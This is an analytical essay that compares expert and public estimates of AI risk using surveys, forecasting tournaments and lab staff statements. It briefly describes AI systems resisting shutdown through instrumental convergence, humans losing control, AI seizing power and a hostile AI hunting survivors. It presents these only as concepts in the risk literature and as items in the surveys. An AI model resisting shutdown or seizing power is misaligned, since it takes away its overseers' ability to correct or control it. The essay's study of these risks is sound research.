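*Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) found that experts saw less risk than the public did. Each participant was shown 15 statements, picked at random from 71, about what AI might do within ten years, from creating many jobs to regarding humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it would be for them personally, how useful it would be, and whether it would be good or bad overall.

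The public sample was 1,100 German adults, chosen to match the population. The team recruited the 119 experts, all academics, through its own networks, email addresses in journals and conference papers, and people who passed the survey on. To count as an expert, a participant needed only basic knowledge of AI and more than a year in the field. Just over half of the experts (62) described their own level as "basic knowledge" or "well-informed" rather than expert.

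Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100. On average, the experts rated the developments as more likely than the public did (25 against 13), less risky (19 against 35) and more useful (15 against −5). Perceived benefits predicted overall judgements about three times as strongly as perceived risks did among the experts, and about twice as strongly among the public.

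The experts thought it much less likely than the public did that AI would destroy humanity or that humans would lose control of it. This is more direct evidence against Graham than the 3% figure is, because both groups rated the likelihood of the same events. But the experts were a small convenience sample with a modest entry requirement, and the statements covered only ten years, so a researcher who expects the danger to arrive in 2045 would rate them as unlikely.

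### Public opinion in late 2026

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five random-sample surveys, and in each one more people viewed AI negatively than positively. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. That ratio of more than five to one was up from about two to one in 2021. A Quinnipiac University poll in March 2026 offered no middle option, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, while 34% expected more good than harm.

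Many Americans also want AI to slow down. In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) chose "too quickly", so AI has not yet divided the parties the way climate change has.

Fear of extinction is also no longer confined to specialists. In another Quinnipiac poll that month, 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser takes the 73% total to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That is fair, but the poll doesn't show how large they think the risk is, since someone can be somewhat concerned about a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.

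This 73% can't meaningfully be compared with the 3% from London, because Quinnipiac's respondents could be concerned about any number of things, while the London team's respondents had to name one. The two figures therefore don't show that the public fears extinction more than 20 times as much as researchers do.

Most of the expert data are also older than the public data. Bao's scientists answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The London team and Pew surveyed their experts in 2024, and Brauner's team released its results that December. Publication dates can hide the age of the data. *Experts and the public have radically different visions of an automated future* (Petrova, 2026) covered Brauner's findings in July 2026, when the answers were at least a year and a half old. AI has advanced greatly since then, and a researcher who thought in 2024 that human-level AI was decades away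 may have changed their mind.

In Pew's surveys, the share of the public more concerned than excited about AI rose only from 51% in 2024 to 52% in 2026. For the gap to have closed, the experts' figure would have had to rise from 15% to about 50% in those two years. That is unlikely, though researchers' concern could easily have risen by a smaller amount.

### Expecting more of both

AI researchers can expect both greater benefits and more severe harms than the public does because they expect more capable systems. An AI able to design new medicines may also be able to design new poisons, while one that never gets much better than a chatbot will do neither.

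Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layperson gives a 20% chance that AI will surpass human experts within twenty years, and a researcher gives an 80% chance. The layperson thinks such an AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a 40% chance of bringing enormous benefits, while the researcher puts these at 5% and 70%. Multiplying gives the layperson a 2% overall chance of catastrophe and an 8% chance of enormous benefits, compared with 4% and 56% for the researcher. The researcher trusts powerful AI more and is far more hopeful overall, but still thinks a catastrophe is twice as likely as the layperson does.

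In August 2026, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked American adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions for *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a study published by Anthropic. The two groups broadly agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of staff expected it to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

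These respondents are not a sample of AI researchers. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (roughly, "A study of differing expectations of AI progress by 2030"), a 2026 Korean summary of the study, the 1,334 staff came from every department of the company. People who expect AI to stall are unlikely to join a frontier lab, and employees of such a lab profit if the technology succeeds. The 10,980 members of the public came from an online panel that anyone could join, a method Roser excluded as unreliable. The gap of 52 percentage points is too large for the panel's flaws to explain, but may overstate the difference between the public and AI researchers in general.

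The study also shows how higher expectations can lead to more worry. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups differ much more in what they think AI will be able to do than in how they think those abilities would affect jobs. If so, an average American who shared the staff's expectations of AI would probably expect more unemployment too.

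This is hard to reconcile with the views of Pew's experts, who were less than half as likely as the public to be highly worried about job losses. In 2024, they may have expected slower progress than Anthropic's staff did in 2026. They may also have thought that new jobs would replace the old ones, or felt secure in their own jobs.

In the London survey, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The term usually means AI that can match people at most mental tasks, though the survey left it undefined. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, though the respondents who wanted this may not be the same people who worried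 most about existential risk or alignment.

Expecting more from AI doesn't always mean fearing catastrophe more. The experts in Brauner's study thought most of the listed developments were more likely than the public did, but thought the destruction of humanity was less likely. This is consistent with their greater trust in powerful AI outweighing their greater confidence that it would arrive. In a 2026 panel, by contrast, experts gave higher odds of a major AI harm than the public did.

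## AI specialists compared with one another

AI specialists differ from the public in more than their knowledge of AI, which complicates comparisons between the two groups. Comparing specialists with one another avoids many of these other differences. If understanding AI makes people worry, the specialists who understand it best should worry more than their colleagues.

Whether AI researchers who understand the subject better worry more about AI risk depends on what counts as understanding. Researchers with long careers or many citations are no more worried than other researchers, and may be slightly less worried. Researchers who know the arguments about AI safety are more worried, but it is hard to tell how many of them learned the arguments because they were already worried.

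### A survey of conference authors in 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field several times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the 2022 and 2023 rounds in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone they could reach who had recently published at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading machine-learning journal. They offered $50 for taking part, and 2,778 people (about 15%) responded.

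The team asked about disaster in two ways. First, every respondent divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The term means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and respondents had to assume that such machines would exist one day. Second, each respondent answered one of three randomly assigned questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

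| What respondents estimated | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect is extremely bad, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

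The median estimate was 10% for extinction from losing control of AI and 5% for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. This is mostly because people answer in round numbers. Very few respondents chose anything between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half of them answer 10% or more. The share who did was 47% for AI in general and 51% for loss of control, a difference small enough to be chance. Nearly identical sets of answers could therefore be reported as AI researchers putting the risk at 5% or at 10%.

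Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This is how a profession can give extinction-like outcomes a median probability of 5% or 10% even though O'Donovan and colleagues found that only 3% of its members name existential risk as their greatest worry.

Rapid progress in AI didn't make researchers more pessimistic, at least at first. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, when ChatGPT was launched, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047, and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median probability was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The 2023 team invited authors from more venues, but those from the original two gave much the same answers as the rest.

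These figures show what researchers thought three years ago, and some of their other forecasts now look wrong. They expected AI to write a best-selling novel about 20 years before it could produce mathematical theorems worth publishing. But in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI already describes AI as "making frontier math breakthroughs". Knowing how to build AI didn't make these researchers good at predicting its progress, though underestimating its abilities doesn't mean they also underestimated its dangers.

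### Objections to the survey

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the best-known objections. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He argues that asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objects that some questions require respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher accepts.

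The assumption that such machines will exist matters for the question on long-run effects. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that they will ever exist, and a 5% chance of disaster if they do, puts the overall chance of disaster at 1%. But the three questions about extinction don't contain this assumption, and their medians were at least as high, so it can't explain the survey's main result.

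It is harder to rule out that the questions put the idea of extinction into people's heads. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 reply to critics, says that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. This makes the survey seem less focused on extinction, but all the respondents still had to estimate the probability of an outcome that some of them might never have brought up. The open question in the London survey is a better guide to what researchers think of unprompted, which for most of them isn't extinction.

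People may also write 5% when they mean something much smaller. In one forecasting study, laypeople's estimates of the risk fell nearly a millionfold when the researchers gave examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0% or 1%. This is a good argument against the idea that respondents were rounding up, but it doesn't show that they thought carefully about the difference between 5% and 0.5%.

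Dietterich's refusal illustrates another problem. If sceptics read the questions and leave while worried researchers stay, the survey will exaggerate concern. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the subject in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Even if all of them would have put the risk at zero, almost half of those who looked would still have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Some people may have ignored the invitation because they recognised the organisers, but AI Impacts thinks few did.

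The best evidence against a large bias comes from respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey described as having discussed them a few times at most. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%. People who took part because they were worried about AI can't have produced that figure.

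Critics have also raised the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support a lot of work on AI risk. AI Impacts says it has little reason to please a funder because money for such surveys is easy to find, and that much of the funding went to respondents as payment, in order to reduce bias. Scientific American also describes a broader complaint, that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts people from the harm AI already does through discrimination and violations of privacy. This complaint does not depend on the survey's figures being wrong.

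AI Impacts concedes that respondents' forecasts are inconsistent and that it isn't clear what disasters they had in mind. Some mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments. The median of 5% is therefore for "extinction or similar disempowerment", not extinction alone, although headline writers tend to shorten it to "extinction".

### Seniority and thought

Grace and colleagues also compared respondents by seniority, which makes it possible to check whether the most accomplished researchers are the most worried.

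| Group | Share giving an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| All respondents | 58% |
| At least 100 citations | 62% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 5 years in their current field | 54% |
| At least 10 years | 51% |
| At least 20 years | 48% |

If anything, concern falls slightly with experience. Researchers with 10,000 citations are also counted among those with at least 100, so the gap between junior and senior researchers is probably somewhat larger than these figures suggest, though it is still small. Senior researchers may be less worried because they remember earlier waves of excitement about AI that came to little, or because they trained on older methods and know less about the newest systems.

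When the team asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Scientists have long said something similar about public concern over nuclear power. The survey result is compatible with a median risk estimate of 5%, because a researcher can think that AI poses a real danger and that most people are afraid of the wrong thing.

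Concern rose with how much respondents had thought about the subject. Those who had thought enough about how smarter-than-human machines would affect society to have their own views gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or similar disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. These medians may exaggerate the difference, because a small shift in the answers can move a median a long way between 5% and 10%. On the question about long-run effects, both groups had a median of 5%.

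Elsewhere, the paper reports a much larger difference, which is probably a mistake. In those figures, 71% of those who had thought more gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of over 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. If the 71% were correct, the first group's median would be above 10%, but the paper gives it as 5%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who answered 10% or more, because both could be true only if nearly everyone who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought answered below 10%.

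Grace and colleagues point out that people may think about AI a lot because it already worries them. Even the smaller difference therefore doesn't show that thinking about AI makes people worry.

### Familiarity with safety arguments

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field tested how well researchers knew the literature on AI's dangers. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, a sixth worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers.

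Respondents rated how well they knew four concepts from AI safety. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI that manages a warehouse and one that searches for new drugs would both do their jobs better if they had more computing power and nobody switched them off. Both could therefore have a reason to resist being shut down, even though nobody gave them a goal of staying alive. This idea is central to most arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous without anyone intending it.

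Most of the experts in the survey were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, a basic argument in AI safety. In the detailed results, 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and the rest knew a little about it. The survey's abstract says that only 21% had heard of it, which is too low because that figure leaves out those who knew a little.

Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it. The more familiar people were with instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, but the correlation was only −.23, which means familiarity accounts for about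 5% of the variation in their answers.

The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but they may account for much of that correlation. They disagreed strongly that the risks are overstated, averaging 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. If they also scored two points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, they alone would produce a correlation of nearly −.2. There might then be little or no link between familiarity and concern among the other AI researchers.

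Another difficulty is that some of the concepts come from a literature written largely by people worried about AI. Respondents also rated their familiarity with "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. The term comes from a 2004 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI. A sceptic could have thought hard about AI's dangers without ever coming across it. The radiation questions in the Colorado and New Mexico survey had the opposite bias, because their correct answers were all reassuring.

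Field's survey included an experiment that could help separate cause from effect. Respondents rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages, assigned at random. Three were warnings: one by Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and one by Leopold Aschenbrenner about rapid AI progress in the near future. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the passages had similar effects.

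This is weak evidence against the idea that researchers are calm only because they haven't heard the arguments. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, so about 22 read each passage, and reading for five minutes is very different from spending a year on the subject. Respondents may also have already heard the arguments and rejected them. One complained that Aschenbrenner's kind of forecast extrapolates naively from a graph.

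In this sample, concern rose with knowledge of how AI could cause harm and fell slightly with knowledge of ordinary machine learning. Graham's claim is therefore true of these experts if "people who understand it well" means people who have studied these harms, and false if it means people who know most about how the systems work.

In Field's survey, 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those percentages add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since someone can believe that a danger is real and that others exaggerate it.

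### People who work on AI safety

Specialists in the dangers of AI give much higher estimates of the risk than other researchers. The Summit on Existential Security is a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, its organisers asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same as the typical conference author's estimate in 2023.

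The two figures aren't quite comparable. The summit question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, including nuclear war and pandemics, while the conference authors estimated the risk from AI alone. The two groups also answered more than two years apart. These differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large, because most people at the summit considered AI the main threat.

The bigger problem is that the organisers invited people because they lead work on existential risk, and few people choose that career if they think the risk is negligible. One critic in the field complained that the organisers had also favoured people with a similar outlook, and had given them memos by prominent members of the same circle to read before the event. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading much of this material, but accepted that an event about existential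 risk selects for people who take it seriously.

This kind of selection doesn't make the estimates wrong. Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, probably because believers are more drawn to the subject, and they still know the arguments better than anyone else. But their greater belief is poor evidence that the arguments are convincing, and the same is true of safety leaders. To learn whether the arguments persuade people, one would need to follow researchers who started without an opinion.

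The attendees also disagreed widely, despite having so much in common. A quarter of them put the risk at 14% or less, and another quarter put it at 50% or more. People who expected human-level AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the relationship was weak. They also didn't all worry about the same thing. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. Nearly three quarters of respondents wanted the field to do more about people using AI to seize power, but on average respondents wanted it to do slightly less about AI systems seizing power for themselves.

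### Staff at the frontier labs

In the 2023 survey, academics and people in industry gave the same median estimate, a 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The survey is less informative about people who build the most advanced systems, because researchers in industry were considerably less likely than academics to take part. Lab staff have since made their concern much more visible.

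In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is "a real risk" of AI advancing faster than people can understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

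A signature shows that someone was willing to be publicly associated with this statement. The signatories know about unreleased systems and earn their living from the technology they want the option to slow down, so it is hard to dismiss their concern as the ignorance of outsiders. But the statement includes no probability of catastrophe, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it as sincerely as someone who put it at 50%. The list of names on the 2023 letter that called for a pause has the same weakness.

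The text is also mild enough to attract people with very different views. Fortune (2026) calls its language careful and slightly vague. The text calls only for the ability to slow down, not for an actual slowdown. The signatories' reasons vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI writes of a "deadly race" and says humanity must slow down together to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google says that if AI will be as transformational as electricity, people should be intentional about how they introduce it. Christian Ryan of Anthropic is concerned about the liberties of the free world.

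The number of signatures also doesn't show what share of lab staff are concerned. If 10,000 people had a real chance to sign, 12% did, but if 50,000 had one, only about 2% did. People who didn't sign may have disagreed with the statement, missed it, or disliked its appeal to the American government. Some who did sign may have found it easier because their chief executive had. Commercial motives could either encourage or discourage signing, since a slowdown would delay a company's products but could protect its lead if it applied to every competitor.

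Some people close to the labs have gone much further. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes growing alarm in the industry after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human feedback, now sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such warnings are better evidence than a signature of what the speaker believes, but they are much weaker evidence of what colleagues believe, because news coverage goes to researchers who resign in alarm rather than to those who stay.

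In August and September 2025, interviewers spoke to 25 leading researchers at frontier labs and universities about the automation of AI research, and 20 of them called it one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The lab researchers took the prospect of explosive progress more seriously than the academics did. This would fit Graham's claim if the lab researchers know something that academics don't. But people who expect explosive progress also have more reason to join a lab. The interviewers also chose the 25 people themselves, so the sample can't represent the whole profession.

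Ordinary AI researchers already knew the idea behind these warnings. An "intelligence explosion" is a feedback loop in which AI does most of the work of improving AI, which makes progress much faster. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked conference authors how likely the argument for such an explosion was to be broadly correct, once machines could do every task better than people. The median answer was "about even chance". The lab staff's statement differs mainly in suggesting that the automation could happen soon.

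Researchers outside the labs may also have become more supportive of slowing AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. The comparison suggests a large change but can't establish one, because the 2023 question was about what would make researchers optimistic, not what anyone should do, and the newer survey's sample and exact wording are unclear. Machine-learning authors picked at random could answer the same question very differently from a group recruited by a campaign.

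### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. They disagree about its dangers, so deferring to the most eminent technical experts does not settle the matter. Hinton and Bengio have warned that AI could endanger civilisation, while LeCun puts the chance of an existential catastrophe below 1%.

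Many distinguished researchers have backed the warnings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio as co-authors, along with Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, presents the paper as a warning from some of AI's top minds that the world isn't ready. But co-authors are as self-selected as signatories, and people who think an intelligence explosion is a fantasy are unlikely to help write a paper about what to do if one happens. The citation figures from 2023 are better evidence about eminent researchers in general, and they show hardly any difference between those researchers and the rest of the field.

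The three prize-winners can't differ much in how well they understand neural networks, so their disagreement must have another source. LeCun thinks today's language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that engineers can build safe limits into the systems that eventually do. Those are predictions about technology that doesn't exist yet, and having invented part of the current technology helps only modestly in making them.

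## Studies that ask the same people about several hazards

Surveys from different fields are hard to compare because they differ in more than the hazard. The Guardian asked climate scientists how warm the world would get, Rothman and Lichter asked energy scientists whether they favoured nuclear power, and AI Impacts asked machine-learning authors for the probability of extinction. One group may sound more alarmed than another because of how the question was worded. A study that asks the same people about several hazards in similar words largely avoids this problem.

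Asking the same people about several hazards also helps show whether one group is more pessimistic in general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and the public puts it at 5%. The gap may come from the researchers' knowledge of AI or from their temperament. If the researchers also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 10% and the public again says 5%, the researchers are probably more pessimistic in general, since they have no special knowledge of nuclear weapons. The gap on AI would suggest something particular to AI only if the two groups agreed about nuclear weapons. Slovic and colleagues asked the same people about thirty hazards in the 1970s, but climate change and AI weren't among them.

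### American scientists and the public

*Public and Scientists' Views on Science and Society* (Funk and Rainie, 2015) compares two surveys that Pew ran in 2014. For the first, Pew interviewed 2,002 American adults by telephone. The second was an online survey of members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), whose members also took part in the Colorado and New Mexico survey. About 19% of the members invited responded, 3,748 in total. The two surveys shared questions on 13 issues, which did not include AI.

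| View | AAAS members | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change is mostly due to human activity | 87% | 50% |
| Climate change is a very serious problem | 77% | 46% |
| World population growth will be a major problem | 82% | 59% |
| Favour more offshore oil drilling | 32% | 52% |
| Favour building more nuclear power plants | 65% | 45% |
| Genetically modified food is generally safe to eat | 88% | 37% |
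| Food grown with pesticides is generally safe to eat | 68% | 28% |
| Childhood vaccines should be compulsory | 86% | 68% |

The second row comes from Pew Research Center's *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue*, which takes the public's 46% from a separate 2015 poll about "global warming".

The same scientists were more worried than the public about climate change and population growth, and less worried about nuclear power, genetically modified crops and pesticides. Neither a generally anxious temperament nor a general faith in technology can explain this, because either would push all the answers in the same direction. The results support Graham's choice of examples, since scientists were more favourable than the public to both nuclear power and vaccines.

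Support for new nuclear plants is an imperfect measure of how much scientists or the public worry about nuclear power. A scientist who fears global warming may want more reactors for that reason alone.

Most of these scientists were not specialists in either field. According to Pew Research Center's *An Elaboration of AAAS Scientists' Views* (2015), half worked in biomedical science, 8% in physics or astronomy, 7% in engineering and 7% in Earth science, which can include people who study earthquakes rather than the climate.

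The answers by discipline give a rough idea of what people closer to each hazard thought. On nuclear power, 79% of physicists and 75% of engineers wanted more plants, compared with 65% of all members. Chemists were less concerned about pesticides than other members. Earth scientists with doctorates and full-time jobs were a little more likely than other members to blame human activity for climate change (93%). But 77% of Earth scientists called it a very serious problem, the same share as among all members. Working in a more relevant discipline therefore did not widen the large gap in concern about the climate between scientists and everyone else.

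### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute compared several hazards in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. The institute's researchers include Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of superforecasters. The tournament had 169 participants, 89 of them superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, the climate or existential risk in general. The institute recruited the superforecasters through the forecasting company Good Judgment and found the experts by advertising and by contacting university departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk.

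Participants first made forecasts alone and wrote down their reasons. They then joined teams, argued about their estimates, wrote up the best case for high and low answers, and revised their forecasts. The four stages lasted several months, so participants thought about their answers for far longer than survey respondents do.

Rewarding people for accurate forecasts of extinction doesn't work, because nobody would be alive to be paid. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring". Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and they scored better if those predictions were close. Persuasive explanations could also win prizes.

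The tournament used the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, more than 10% of people dying within five years, and defined extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The table gives the median estimates for 2100.

| Hazard | Catastrophe: experts on that hazard | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Extinction: experts on that hazard | Extinction: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
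| AI | 12% | 2.13% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 8% | 4% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3% | 0.8% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.85% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Any cause (all experts) | 20% | 9% | 6% | 1% |

The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute. The nuclear figures come from the institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?*, the biological figures from Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and the totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

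Some of the expert groups were very small. About 30 AI experts and 13 nuclear experts answered these questions. The institute asked about biological catastrophe and extinction in separate surveys instead of the team discussions, because it feared that participants would come up with dangerous ideas. Only seven biological experts completed the last of these surveys.

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. These estimates are compatible because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and still leave survivors on remote islands, whereas a hostile AI might hunt survivors down.

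Superforecasters also didn't allocate resources according to their own probabilities. When the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the hazards, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. Someone can think nuclear war is the more likely disaster and still want the next researcher to work on AI, for instance because fewer people already do.

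### Whether experts rated their own hazard higher

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters did for the hazards they study, except for catastrophes from natural pathogens. AI experts were therefore not unusual in being more worried than superforecasters about their own subject.

The gap between experts and superforecasters was much wider for AI than for nuclear risk when they estimated the chance of a catastrophe, but only slightly wider for extinction. AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, more than five times the superforecasters' figure, while nuclear experts put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at only twice the superforecasters' figure. If the AI experts had also been twice as pessimistic as the superforecasters, they would have said about 4%. For extinction, the AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters' and the nuclear experts' was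 about seven times. The largest ratio was for extinction from an engineered pathogen, where the experts' estimate was 100 times as high, although it came from seven people.

The nuclear results also include 45 experts in other fields, who put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 8%, the same as the nuclear experts. For 2030 and 2050 they were slightly more worried than the nuclear experts. Knowledge of nuclear weapons therefore can't explain why the nuclear experts gave twice the superforecasters' estimate. One possible explanation is that 42% of the people who took part as experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

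Nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.55%, compared with 0.19% among experts in other fields. Much of the disagreement about extinction concerned nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Some participants believed that even a war between India and Pakistan could have this effect, while others doubted that a global war would. Nuclear expertise might help people judge this question, but 13 people are too few to show that it caused the difference in estimates.

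Hadshar's summary compares AI experts only with superforecasters, so it doesn't show whether AI experts were also more worried about AI than other experts. Comparing AI experts with other experts would test Graham's claim better, since the nuclear results show how much the superforecasters differed from experts of every kind.

The college graduates who answered a parallel survey were more worried about nuclear weapons than any of these groups. Their median estimates were 10% for a catastrophe by 2100 and 2% for extinction. The extinction figure deserves little weight, because the same project found that laypeople's estimates can fall nearly a millionfold when researchers ask for them differently.

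### People who worried about everything

Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, and the institute describes these correlations as high. A person's estimate of AI risk therefore partly reflects a general view of how dangerous the world is. A survey limited to AI can't separate that view from concern specific to AI.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, offers one explanation in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). People may differ in how fragile they think the world is, or in how well they expect governments to respond to new dangers, and those beliefs would affect their estimates for every hazard. A simpler possibility is that some people give higher numbers than others for anything improbable. Someone who writes 1%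 for "very unlikely" will look ten times as worried as someone who writes 0.1%, even if they are equally worried.

The biological forecasts suggest that people don't always connect their estimates of catastrophic risk with their forecasts of the events that would cause a catastrophe. Biological experts gave an engineered pathogen a 3% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, but their median forecast was for zero biological attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050. The superforecasters were less worried about catastrophe but expected slightly more of these attacks. The experts may have thought the danger would come after 2050, or from accidents. Williams also suggests that they may have been thinking of another cause, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

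### Why the two sides didn't converge

Months of discussion barely brought experts and superforecasters closer together, which suggests that they didn't differ simply because each side knew things the other didn't. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, although participants could win money by persuading others. The groups moved apart on extinction from engineered pathogens. Between the surveys before and after the tournament, the superforecasters' estimate fell by a factor of about ten, while the experts' rose slightly. Half of the biological experts didn't complete the second survey, so the rise may be due to who dropped out.

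Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, argue that participants may have been looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for dates too distant for the outcome to embarrass them. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were about AI in the long run. Another reading is that they expected ordinary progress for a few years and a disaster decades later, which would make their moderate short-range forecasts consistent with their extreme long-range ones.

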